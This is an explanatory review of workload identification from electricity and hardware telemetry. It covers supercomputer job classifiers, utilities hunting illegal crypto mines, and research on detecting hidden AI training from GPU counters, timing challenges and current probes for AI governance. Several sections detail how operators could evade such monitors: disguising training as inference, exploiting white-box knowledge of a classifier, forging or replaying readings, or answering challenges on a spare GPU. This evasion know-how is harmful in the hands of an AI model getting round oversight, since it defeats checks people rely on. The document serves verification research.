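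Some scientific programs also draw power in a distinctive cycle. Jain and colleagues recorded a materials simulation, LSMS, that leaves the GPU almost idle between short bursts of very high power, because only one step of its calculation runs on the GPU. The cycle takes tens of seconds, much longer than a typical training step, so a fast meter could distinguish the two. This would be harder with Summit's ten-second averages, which retain at most about 3% of a swing that repeats every second. The classifier there therefore relied on slower changes.

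### Measured profiles of AI work

Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads*, found that traditional simulations typically drew more power on average than machine learning on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. The machine-learning jobs did fluctuate in power at the end of each epoch, one full pass through the training data. On Summit, by contrast, most machine-learning jobs were in the high-power groups. A job's average power probably depends more on how well the program uses the machine than on whether it is AI.

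In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) compared the power use of training and inference clusters in Microsoft's cloud to find out how many more servers would fit under the same power limit. Training clusters came within about 3% of the limit at their peaks because their servers peaked together. Inference clusters left about 21% unused because their servers, which also had high individual peaks, reached them at different times.

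A verifier with a slow meter could look for this gap, but it isn't a stable sign of inference. POLCA is designed to let the operator fill the unused capacity with about 30% more servers, and an inference cluster would then run close to its limit too.

More recent measurements are much more detailed. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded processor and GPU power every tenth of a second on Kestrel, a supercomputer at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. Each node had four H100 GPUs. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on up to 16 nodes, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ran inference with Llama 3 on a single node.

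Fine-tuning began with about three minutes of loading and set-up. Power then fluctuated quickly with the training steps, apart from occasional quiet periods. The average power and its standard deviation both grew in proportion to the number of nodes. If the nodes had fluctuated independently, going from 2 to 16 would have multiplied the standard deviation by about 2.8 instead of 8. This supports the idea that the power use of training machines rises and falls together, although some of the variation came from slow changes such as the set-up period. Vercellino and colleagues measured GPU power with NVIDIA's software, and if that returned its default one-second average, the real swings within each step were larger than recorded.

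Stable Diffusion's power use varied more, ranging from about 12 to 48 kilowatts on 16 nodes. It varied most during evaluation, when the run paused training to generate test images. Generating images with a model is inference, so a single training job can contain both training and inference, and its largest power swings need not come from the training steps.

In the inference tests, a node's power rose with the request rate and levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, out of a rated 3.5, at around 25 requests a second. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling. Once power has levelled off, extra requests make users wait longer but don't raise it further. A fully loaded inference server is therefore easy to mistake for one doing other steady work if the meter shows only average power.

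The timing of the swings also helps distinguish training from inference. In the traces of Wang and colleagues, the period of the swings during training followed the length of a step. When power swung regularly during inference, the period was close to the average time taken to answer a request, so it depended mainly on how long the answers were. Power during continuous inference also stayed well above idle, without the deep drops that occur when a fine-tuning run saves its work. That difference may be less dependable than it looks, because Vercellino and colleagues also saw sudden drops in some inference tests.

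Much of this contrast could disappear at the scale of a building. Vercellino and colleagues used their recordings to simulate a year, in one-minute steps, at two data centres, one for training and fine-tuning and the other for inference. With 60% of the nodes in use on average, peak power was 1.54 times the average at the training site and 1.52 times at the inference site. Both sites also had a daily cycle, because the people who submit training jobs keep regular hours too.

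### Why a verifier would do worse

Except for the second one on Summit, these classifiers chose from a fixed list, and an ordinary classifier must pick something from its list even when the right answer isn't there. Copos and Peisert defend their short list by arguing that 10 to 50 applications make up 60 to 80% of the work at many scientific centres. That assumption is fair for a centre that publishes its software and screens its users. But an AI company writes much of its own software and changes it often, and a verifier would learn what is on the list mainly from the company.

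The researchers also knew when each job began and ended. Summit and the Berkeley rack both gave each node to one job at a time, and Karimi and colleagues needed the scheduler's logs to separate one job's power from another's. An outside verifier with a meter on the building would measure only the total power. The operator could supply the logs, but then the result would depend on records kept by the party under inspection.

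The classifiers had also usually been trained on earlier runs of the programs they had to identify, and the benchmarks ran repeatedly on the same machines, often with identical inputs. The lower scores for the MPI programs and for later months on Summit show how much modest changes matter, even when nobody makes them to confuse the classifier. None of these studies trained a classifier at one centre and tested it at another.

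A verifier's task would be easier in one respect. Confusing two similar image networks counts as an error in the MIT challenge, but many such errors wouldn't matter to a verifier who only needs to distinguish two or three broad classes, such as training and inference, instead of 26 or 119. Some other errors, such as mistaking inference for training, would matter more, and they can be hard to avoid because the two can have similar average power on the same GPUs.

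The scientists who ran these jobs also had no reason to hide them. Copos and Peisert say they do not consider users who try to avoid detection, and acknowledge that someone might find ways to make their classifier mislabel a program. Only later experiments, which used readings from the GPU's own counters, tested classifiers on deliberately disguised jobs.

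## Finding cryptocurrency mining from electricity use

Unlike the scientists in those experiments, people who mine cryptocurrency without permission have good reason to hide it. Utilities in several countries have looked for these miners with ordinary electricity meters and found thousands of mines. But the meters mostly revealed customers who used far too much electricity or stole it, and investigators then needed other evidence to show that those customers were mining.

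### Why a mine draws steady power

A miner's chance of earning a reward is proportional to the number of guesses the miner's machines make, so every pause costs money. Most miners join a pool, which divides the rewards among its members. The machines need an internet connection to the pool, but each one can keep guessing without waiting for the others.

Bitcoin miners mostly use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that can calculate one hash function and nothing else. Shakoor (2024), in *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection*, gives the power draw of the latest machines as 0.0295 watts for every billion guesses a second. A machine that makes 100 trillion guesses a second therefore draws

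100,000 × 0.0295 = 2,950 watts.

That is more than twice the average draw of a US household. Parshall reports a similar figure from Iran, where the head of the state grid company said that 240,000 seized machines had drawn about 800 megawatts, or 3.3 kilowatts each.

By Shakoor's figures, a GPU needs about 7,000 times as much energy as an ASIC for each Bitcoin guess, so people with GPUs usually mine other currencies. Their load is steady for the same reason an ASIC's is. The type of chip matters more to an inspector, because ASICs can only be mining, whereas GPUs could be rendering films or running an AI model.

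Some mines draw power less steadily. Owners may switch off when electricity is expensive, and Shakoor describes businesses that run mining machines on holidays. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports in *Irkutsk courts confirm 650 million rubles in damages from crypto mining* that mining is banned in parts of Russia's Irkutsk region from mid-November to mid-March. A mine that obeyed the ban would stop when electric heaters use the most power. The power used for cooling also changes with the weather, so a mine's total load may rise on hot afternoons even if the chips draw constant power.

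### Customers who used too much in Kuwait and Russia

In spring 2025 Kuwait's electricity ministry investigated about 100 homes in the Al-Wafra area. Their load stayed high, without the usual daily or seasonal changes, according to The Times Kuwait's *Ministry detects cryptocurrency mining activities in 100 homes in Al-Wafra*. Some used more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours in March, nearly 20 times as much as their neighbours. That averages 134 kilowatts over the month's 744 hours, enough to run about 45 of the machines above if none went to cooling.

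This gave the ministry a list of suspicious addresses. The ministry sent inspectors to the area, and the communications regulator helped by tracing internet addresses linked to mining. After a security operation, electricity use in Al-Wafra fell by 55%, according to Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). The fall suggests that the targeted homes had been using a large share of the area's electricity, but it doesn't show that they used all of that electricity for mining. Neither article gives the number of homes where inspectors found mining machines, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

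In Irkutsk, the regional electricity company looks for people who run a business on the household tariff. According to ForkLog's *Russia Begins Identifying 'Home' Miners for Liability*, Russia's deputy energy minister said that high consumption and changes in load raise suspicion, and an inspector then visits. Parshall reports that one warning sign is a flat that uses more than 30 to 40% of its building's electricity. Over five years the company filed 2,113 lawsuits and won 1,348, with more than 400 still in court. These results don't measure how accurate the meter data were, because the company chose which cases to bring and could use evidence from inspections.

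ForkLog's *Miner fined 1.5 million rubles in Irkutsk* describes a case in which the electricity use of a 25-square-metre room had risen more than 60-fold. The defendant claimed to have been making distilled water. DL News' *Investigators find scores of crypto mining farms disguised as chicken coops* describes others who blame car chargers or heated chicken coops. Hourly readings could test some of these excuses. A car charger stops when the battery is full, and a chicken coop needs little heating in summer. But a still could run day and night on a steady heating element, so meter readings alone couldn't rule out distilling.

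Engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, found a more specific test. They cut off the internet in two villages without warning, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, about what 900 mining machines use. Heaters and pumps keep running without the internet. Other kinds of server might stop, but two villages are unlikely to have three megawatts of them. This account comes from an appendix to Parshall's paper. Parshall says AI wrote the appendix, so the details need some caution, although it cites a news report for this case.

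### Miners who steal electricity

Many miners avoid paying for electricity by connecting their machines to the supply ahead of the meter, so the customer's meter readings look normal however steady the mine's load is. The Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022) describes one such conviction in Malaysia. Electricity theft by miners costs the country about RM700 million a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

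A utility can still compare the power that enters a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters:

unbilled power = power supplied − total of customers' meters − losses in the lines.

If a transformer supplies 150 kilowatts, the customers' meters add up to 120, and the lines lose 5, someone is taking 25 kilowatts without paying. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, has been trying out transformer meters to detect such theft, according to the news site The Vibes (2025). Shakoor notes that the method works only if every customer has a smart meter and the meters' clocks agree.

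The comparison shows roughly where the electricity disappears but not who takes it or why. BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, Canada, used it to look for cannabis farms. The comparison also can't find a mine that pays its bill, because that mine adds the same amount to the supply and to the customers' total.

Smart meters probably detected only a minority of Malaysia's mines. Parshall cites government figures of 14,489 premises that mined with stolen electricity from 2020 to 2025, and 5,133 electricity thefts of all kinds that smart meters detected from 2021 to 2025. Even if all those thefts were for mining, they would cover only about a third of the premises. The utility also checks meters for tampering and searches with drones and handheld heat detectors. In the Russian city of Makhachkala, residents' complaints about voltage surges led police and utility staff to 620 mining machines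 in an underground car park. Heat and noise can also reveal a mine, though Shakoor warns that quieter machines and good ventilation often hide mines from such searches.

### Programs that search meter data for mines

*Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (Amiri and Askari, 2022) presents a two-stage method for automating the search, according to Shakoor. The program first picks out customers whose consumption has changed noticeably from similar times in the past. A decision tree, trained on examples of miners and other customers, then examines the date and time, power, reactive power, voltage and power factor (the cos φ in Hart's equations).

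Shakoor reports that this approach often mistakes water pumps and electric heaters for miners. Heaters are probably confused with miners because many computer power supplies, like heating elements, draw little reactive power. Heaters are also far more common than mines, so even a small error rate could produce mostly false alarms. The first stage can also miss mines. If a factory owner shuts down part of a production line and uses its electricity for mining, total consumption hardly changes.

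In *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches*, Dindar and Gül (2021) measured real mining sites on the neutral line, the supply's return wire, and concluded that utilities could recognise mines from their harmonics. Harmonics are currents at multiples of the mains frequency, which arise when a power supply draws current in a distorted wave. Shakoor objects that other devices produce similar harmonics and that those of many customers mix on a shared line. Harmonics also depend more on the power supply than on the program, so ordinary servers with similar supplies would probably look much like mining machines.

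Shakoor's survey gives no error rates for either method, so it is hard to judge how useful they are. Researchers at South Ural State University in Russia developed a smart meter to identify miners, and www1.ru (2025) reports an accuracy of 98% in a trial covering nine cities. The underlying method forecasts how much electricity a household should use, taking account of the weather, the family's circumstances and the altitude. The 98% appears to describe the accuracy of that forecast, not the share of miners that the meter identifies.

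### Other large, flat loads

A search for flat loads would probably catch few innocent customers, but estimates of how few differ by a factor of several hundred. Parshall examined 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts and found only six (about 0.8%) with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of US commercial buildings, the share was about 0.002%. The measured buildings weren't a representative sample, and the model may leave out unusual buildings. The measured share rose to 4% when Parshall counted buildings that were flat in at least one month of the year, so a search should cover many months.

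Parshall counted only buildings, which leaves out sites such as pumping stations. This matters because pumps are among the loads that, according to Shakoor, programs misidentify as miners.

Indoor cannabis farms use as much electricity as many cryptocurrency mines do, but growers switch off the lights for part of the day. A typical farm in the Canadian police records that Parshall cites lit its plants for 18 hours a day for one month and 12 hours a day for the next two. Hourly readings would easily show this daily cycle, but a monthly bill wouldn't. However, a grower with two equal rooms could light them in opposite shifts to keep total electricity use nearly flat.

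A cold store, like a mine, runs day and night. Its compressors use more power in hot weather and after warm goods arrive, which should make its load less steady than the mining chips' load. But a mine's cooling also responds to the weather, and a large store has many compressors switching on and off at different times, which partly evens out its load. Telling the two apart might take months of hourly readings, or a site visit.

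Busy servers are the hardest loads to distinguish from mining. About 116,000 US commercial buildings contain a data-centre room, according to the survey data that Parshall used. Power use in some of these rooms follows office hours, but a server that always has work waiting can draw nearly constant power. Sixteen H100 GPUs and the servers around them use about 16 kilowatts before cooling, as much as five or six modern mining machines. If both ran all day, hourly average power readings could not distinguish them. Parshall proposes looking for large, flat loads to find hidden AI training, and the same search would also find mines. An authority could ask the owners of such sites what they run, although US miners went to court over a government survey of their electricity use.

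### Recognising the calculation inside the processor

Some miners hijack other people's computers, so they don't need premises of their own. Parshall reports that officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu traced 4,502 internet addresses used for mining, and about 21% belonged to hijacked machines at public bodies, universities or companies. One busy laptop adds too little to a building's electricity use to stand out on the meter. Investigators can look for connections to known mining pools, but Shakoor notes that miners can disguise these by routing their traffic through another server.

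*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) instead uses hardware performance counters (HPC), which count events inside the processor, such as failed attempts to find data in the chip's fast memory. These counters don't measure power, but the method relies on the same repetition. A mining program runs one algorithm over and over, so the events the algorithm causes most often soon dominate the counts. For example, Bitcoin's algorithm mainly uses the processor's arithmetic, while the algorithm for Monero, another currency, relies more on memory.

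Gangwal and colleagues recorded the mining of 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 other demanding tasks, including video calls, games and scientific simulations, on two laptops. They recorded each task 50 times for 30 seconds, reading 28 counters ten times a second. They then reduced the 8,400 readings in each recording to 336 features by calculating 12 statistics for each counter, such as its average and variance. A random forest trained on 90% of the recordings classified the remaining 10%.

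The classifier distinguished mining from other work with an F1 score of 1.000 on one laptop and 0.999 on the other, and five-second recordings were enough for similar scores. It also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs missing from its training data, with an F1 score of at least 0.997. This result is more convincing because different Bitcoin mining programs must all calculate the same hash function.

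The test was easier for the non-mining programs because all 11 appeared in the training data, so it didn't measure how often the classifier would raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar one. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking a computer every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day, would produce about 17 false alarms daily. Splitting the data randomly may also have inflated the score, as it did on Summit. *Cybersecurity Approaches to Cryptojacking Detection* compared three classifiers on a different set of mining data. All three were nearly perfect with a random split, but one missed more mining when tested on later data.

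A classifier trained on one laptop worked on another with the same processor, but not on one with a different processor. Gangwal and colleagues think this is manageable because manufacturers release a limited number of new processor models, and someone would only need to record each one once.

They acknowledge that a miner could evade detection by slowing down or running unrelated calculations at the same time, but either would reduce the miner's earnings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which includes mining among the non-AI work in its GPU experiments, compares this loss to the computing speed a developer would give up to disguise AI training. A thief who mines for profit has little reason to accept a large loss, but an AI developer might, because the finished model could be worth far more than the wasted computing time.

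## Classifying GPU work from the chip's own counters

Gangwal and colleagues only predicted how a miner might evade their classifier. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested evasion, using AI training instead of mining. They built a classifier that reads a GPU's counters, then disguised training runs to get past it. They did this for five rounds, retraining the classifier on the disguised runs before trying new disguises.

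Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes an international agreement to restrict AI training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers explains that such restrictions would still allow physics simulations, graphics and inference on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore need to recognise training without seeing everything on the chip.

### Nine counters read once a second

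The classifier uses nine counters that every recent NVIDIA GPU provides. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari cite another method that reads more detailed counters and makes programs 13 to 54 times slower. None of the nine reveals the code, the training data or the model's weights, so cloud customers would have less reason to object.

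Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised) and 352 were inference. The other 185 included simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

The software cuts each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each one. These include the average and spread of every counter and how regularly power and chip use repeat. A random forest of 400 trees then classifies the window. In the version meant for deployment, one forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest uses only how the readings change over time, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Otherwise it might learn how much power particular models use on particular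 GPUs, and an evader could disguise training by matching the levels of an inference job.

Fixed levels would be a poor guide in any case. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari calculated the arithmetic intensity (the number of calculations per byte fetched from memory) of 286 set-ups that involved no training. For 101 of them, or 35%, it was within the range they had found for training, and some prompt reading matched training almost exactly.

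### Familiar work and unfamiliar GPUs

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and had a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. These rates are almost the same as those in the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 sites were training in secret and about three quarters of the flagged sites were false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari present this score as a baseline without disguises, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include disguised ones. They kept all the windows from a run together when they split the data, so no run was in both the training and test data. However, the training data could have included other runs of the same program or the same disguise. When they used only undisguised work and held out each program in turn, the average score was 97.6%.

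A false-alarm rate of 3.1% per window is too high for a monitor that acts on every flag. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so a GPU that never trained anything would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. The classifier gives a probability of training, so a user can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. But the recordings didn't include any inference service with many simultaneous users. Such services are a large part of what AI data centres run, and the false-alarm rate on them could be quite different.

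The classifier transferred to new hardware better than the tests on household appliances would suggest. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn, trained the classifier on the other eight, and tested it on undisguised work on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the models and at least 99.4% for the B200. The variety of chips in the training data mattered. A classifier trained on only one data-centre model still scored above 90% on the others, but one trained on a consumer model often scored below 50% on data-centre models. Many of the programs used to test each left-out model had probably also run on the other eight, whereas an inspector at an unfamiliar company would face new programs as well as new chips.

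### Five rounds of disguise

After each round, the retrained classifier detected the disguises it had trained on 100% of the time. That doesn't predict much about how well it would detect a real evader, who would choose a disguise the verifier had no examples of. So for each of their 20 families of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on undisguised work and the other families, then tested it on the one they had left out.

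| Round | Type of disguise | Detection by the classifier from the previous round | Detection after retraining, with the disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
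| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training shared among GPUs | 71–100% | at least 99.6% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the round 4 classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average held-out detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families in the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two from the fifth round included. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) gives the average for held-out disguises as 98.2%, but that is the score for familiar work.

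The average counts every family equally, but an evader would look for the most effective one. Before the fifth round, the most effective was a disguise from the first round, which the classifier detected only 59% of the time.

Even the held-out test gives the classifier some advantage, because it has usually trained on other disguises of a similar type. The third column of the table better shows what would happen when somebody first used an entirely new type. In round 3, for example, the existing classifier caught only about half of the training disguised as inference. But Rahman and Tajdari designed each round to exploit weaknesses they had found in the classifier, which an outsider might not know about. In practice, the detection rate for a new disguise is probably somewhere between the held-out rate and the rate in the third column.

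Training on several GPUs was the hardest work to hide, and it is also the most important case because large models need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the difficulty to the traffic between GPUs, which have to exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. None of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have detected it indirectly, perhaps through brief changes in power and chip use while the GPUs waited for each other.

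The researchers tested at most eight GPUs in a single server and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. They expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. This is plausible, but the connections between servers differ from those inside one, and the researchers did not try to disguise training on a large cluster. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. An evader who rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chip would have more control over the chip's power use.

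Disguising training also slows it down. If a disguise leaves a chip only a fifth of its time for training, the developer needs five times as many chips or five times as long. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this would be uneconomic for the largest models, but they leave to future research how much an evader who knows the classifier would lose.

### What the energy cost of training can reveal

Rahman and Tajdari argue that evaders may learn to hide everything except energy use. Inference needs only the forward pass, while training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much calculation as inference and, they argue, three times as much energy. An evader could move this energy use around or train less, but couldn't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

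The factor of three is a reasonable estimate when both kinds of work use the chip equally well. But it is a ratio per token, and a power meter doesn't count tokens. It measures only the product:

energy = number of tokens × energy per token.

Suppose inference takes 1 joule per token and training takes 3. A reading of 3 million joules would then fit either 3 million tokens of inference or 1 million tokens of training. A power reading is ambiguous in the same way, because a GPU drawing 600 watts could be processing 600 tokens a second in inference or 200 in training. In the recordings of Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning approached the same kind of power ceiling as inference.

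The energy per token isn't fixed either. When a server writes answers for many users at once, each fetch of the model's weights from memory serves all of them. Wang and colleagues found that handling 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) likewise concludes that energy per token depends on more than the model, since the number of requests handled together can change it several-fold. Inference on a server with few requests could easily use more energy per token than efficient training. So even an exact count of tokens wouldn't reveal training unless the verifier also knew how the server had processed them.

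The ratio does limit how much training can be done with a given amount of energy. Suppose a service reads 900 million tokens of prompts a day, and its operator could use 10% more energy without attracting attention. The extra energy would be enough to read another 90 million tokens, but to train on only about 30 million. A verifier with a trusted record of the service's work could use this to estimate the most hidden training that could have taken place. The estimate would be rough, because the energy per calculation also varies with the number format and the chip's settings.

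Rahman and Tajdari support their argument with POLCA, which reports that Microsoft's inference clusters drew less power than its training clusters. But that gap came mostly from inference servers peaking at different times, which is a different effect from the extra energy of a backward pass.

The classifier's design also suggests that energy isn't what reveals training. Rahman and Tajdari added a measure of cumulative energy in the third round to help counter disguises, but they say the forest that separates training from inference uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings. They expect energy to matter more as evaders learn to hide other signs, though they call this speculative.

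### Evaders who know the classifier

In the fifth round, the evader could examine the workings of the round 4 classifier (white-box access) and produced two families of disguise. In the held-out test, the retrained classifier detected 87% of the first, which fine-tuned a whole model, and 43% of the second, which used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The 43% is a rough figure because it averages just three variants. LoRA adjusts an existing model and is poorly suited to building a new one, so this weakness would matter more for a rule against secret modifications than for one against training new frontier models.

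The range of 43 to 87% is also too favourable to the verifier. The evader had studied the round 4 classifier, but these rates come from a later version that the evader had not seen and that had been trained on other white-box disguises. With the round 4 classifier, detection ranged from 6 to 100%.

Rahman and Tajdari call white-box access to the classifier "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply posted on LessWrong by the end of July 2026, argues that white-box access should be the normal assumption. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the classifier before accepting its results, so the evader would receive a copy under the agreement without having to steal it. The reply suggests publishing the method but keeping secret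 when the verifier takes each measurement and which data it samples.

Which view is right depends on the evader. A cloud provider can keep its classifier private, so a customer would probably have to steal it or get inside help to learn how it works. The reply is more convincing for agreements between states. MIRI says the method could help states verify chip use when dealing with "untrusted rivals". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another verification proposal on the same forum, assumes for generality that the two sides are states with the world's most advanced cyberattack capabilities. Such a state might well be able to steal a classifier that the agreement kept secret.

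The reply also questions whether the added expense and delay of disguising a workload would deter everyone. They would deter a company seeking profit, but someone preparing a catastrophic misuse of AI might accept both.

It isn't clear whether repeated white-box rounds would eventually produce a classifier that resists evasion, or whether an evader with the latest version would always get past it. Rahman and Tajdari ran only one such round and call for more. In November, Kimpson tested a different kind of detector, but not against an operator who adapts to it (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

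### Forged readings and protected hardware

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. The software that reports the counters runs on the host, the computer that contains the GPU, and someone with full control of the host can change what it reports. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could make up the readings, or record the readings from an authorised job and replay them while training a model. A better classifier would not help, because the data it received would look exactly like permitted work.

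A cloud customer usually can't do this, because the provider controls the operating system. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply most directly to providers checking their customers. Such checks could also help when a developer splits a training run among several providers, if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

An operator who owns the machines controls all the software. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware with three protections:

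- The GPU delivers its readings by a route that the operator can't alter.
- The hardware signs the readings with a built-in key. The signature also covers a fresh number, so the operator can't pass off an old recording as new.
- The monitoring program proves that it is the approved version, so the operator can't replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, say that the tamper-resistant route and monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine "do not yet exist". NVIDIA's latest data-centre chips have a confidential computing mode that protects a customer's work from the host and can prove what software is running, but according to the LessWrong reply, it doesn't protect the path the counter readings take.

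Extending that mode to the counters might not be enough. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that researchers have already broken it at low cost, and that NVIDIA doesn't claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the suspect owns the chip and can spend months attacking it.

A meter at the wall could expose some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to check the GPU's power counter on a desktop computer, measuring the whole machine's power once a second during 49 programs. For undisguised work, wall power rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU's counter reported, so the counter was fairly accurate when nobody had tampered with it. Some of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which the GPU's counters missed. The machine then drew 180 to 230 watts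 more than the GPU alone, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

An operator who forged the counters would have to keep them consistent with such a meter. That would be easy if the hidden job drew about as much power as the job in the forged readings. Small differences would also be harder to notice on a meter shared by many servers than they were on one desktop.

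### Timing a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that would remain reliable even if the operator could tamper with both the host and the GPU. Their verifier sends the GPU a task and measures how long it takes to return the correct answer, instead of reading counters. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should be late.

Three of the tasks load different parts of the chip. One is a memory-intensive puzzle like those in cryptocurrency mining. Another is a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores can't speed it up, and its duration is very predictable. The third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores, the units that do most AI calculations. A language model running on the same GPU delayed the answers to all three, and larger models caused longer delays in the mining puzzle and the matrix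 task. Monfared and colleagues designed these tasks to run continuously, which uses a noticeable amount of power and slows legitimate work.

The fourth task tests what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier stores a large block of random data there, 60 gigabytes in the tests on an H100, and at unpredictable times asks for a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter model did not fit beside the block and displaced part of it, which visibly delayed the answer. This check uses almost no extra power, but it occupies memory that legitimate work might need.

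Rahman and Tajdari describe these measurements as a way to detect training, but Monfared and colleagues tested them only alongside inference. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy or its memory is full, which either training or inference could cause. Monfared and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, and they call the measurements heuristic indicators rather than proof.

An operator could also answer the challenges on a different GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the hardware by the tiny rounding errors in its calculations, but these identify only the model of GPU, not the individual chip. They accept that an operator could pass the work to another GPU of the same model. This would be a serious loophole for a verifier, since an operator could answer the challenges on a spare H100 while the monitored one ran a training job.

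Rahman has since turned to measurements from outside the chip. In a Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in the operating system could let an evader insert false readings. The proposed equipment includes a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe.

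## Classifying GPU work with a current probe the inspector owns

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested a current probe on NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU. Both used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits round the GPU's supply cables. The coil is cheap (Rahman's budget on Manifund allows $150 for one). Because the inspector owns it, the operator can't forge its readings as they could the chip's own counters, and can change them only by changing the work. But the inspector needs physical access to the machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably have to monitor on site all the time.

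The coil responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, so neither study measured how much energy the GPU used, and the detectors had to rely on how the current fluctuated. Rahman and Tajdari expected energy use to be the hardest thing for an evader to hide.

### Learning prohibited work or recording permitted work

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to classify work from such measurements. In the default approach, the verifier runs training, inference and other work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the labelled recordings, and applies it to the operator's chips. They doubt that this would work against a state, partly because the operator may use different models, software or even chips from the verifier's. The operator can also run code that changes the readings. For example, if training keeps a chip's arithmetic units 40% busy on average and inference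 keeps them 20% busy, the operator could slow training down to match inference. This would double the time or the number of chips that training needs, but a government determined to break an agreement might accept that.

The alternative is a signature check, which learns only the declared work and flags anything unlike it. The inspector first reads the operator's code to confirm that the chips are running the declared work, such as a particular language model, and records their power use as they run it. After that, the inspector needs only the power readings, unless they stop matching the recording.

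A signature check is harder to evade than a classifier because hidden training has to look like the specific work the operator declared, not just unlike training. The inspector also needs to see little sensitive data. A model should draw power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so the operator can use harmless questions for the recording.

The drawback is that inspectors need access to the code, both at the start and whenever the operator introduces a new kind of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. They also acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running.

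Baker and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that the verifier record the declared work on its own hardware. This needs less access to the operator's machines, but the recordings have to match chips at another site. They think a label of "training" or "inference" is too coarse to verify compliance by itself, and expect signatures of specific work to be more informative.

### Recognising training in five seconds of current

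Gargiulo and Kulp tested the default approach on 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They ran each model in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the corrections from several batches before changing the weights. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data and an idle GPU. They recorded each model ten times in each of the four ways, and each non-AI workload ten times, for a total of 930 ordinary traces. Each trace lasted five seconds, with about ten million readings a second.

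The classifier uses 30 features. Most describe the spectrum, such as the share of the fluctuation in each of 14 frequency bands. The rest come from the envelope, which is the strength of the fluctuations in each successive two-millisecond window. The coil can't measure slow patterns directly, but they appear in the envelope because the fast fluctuations grow and shrink as the chip moves from one stage of its work to the next. None of the features depends on the overall size of the current.

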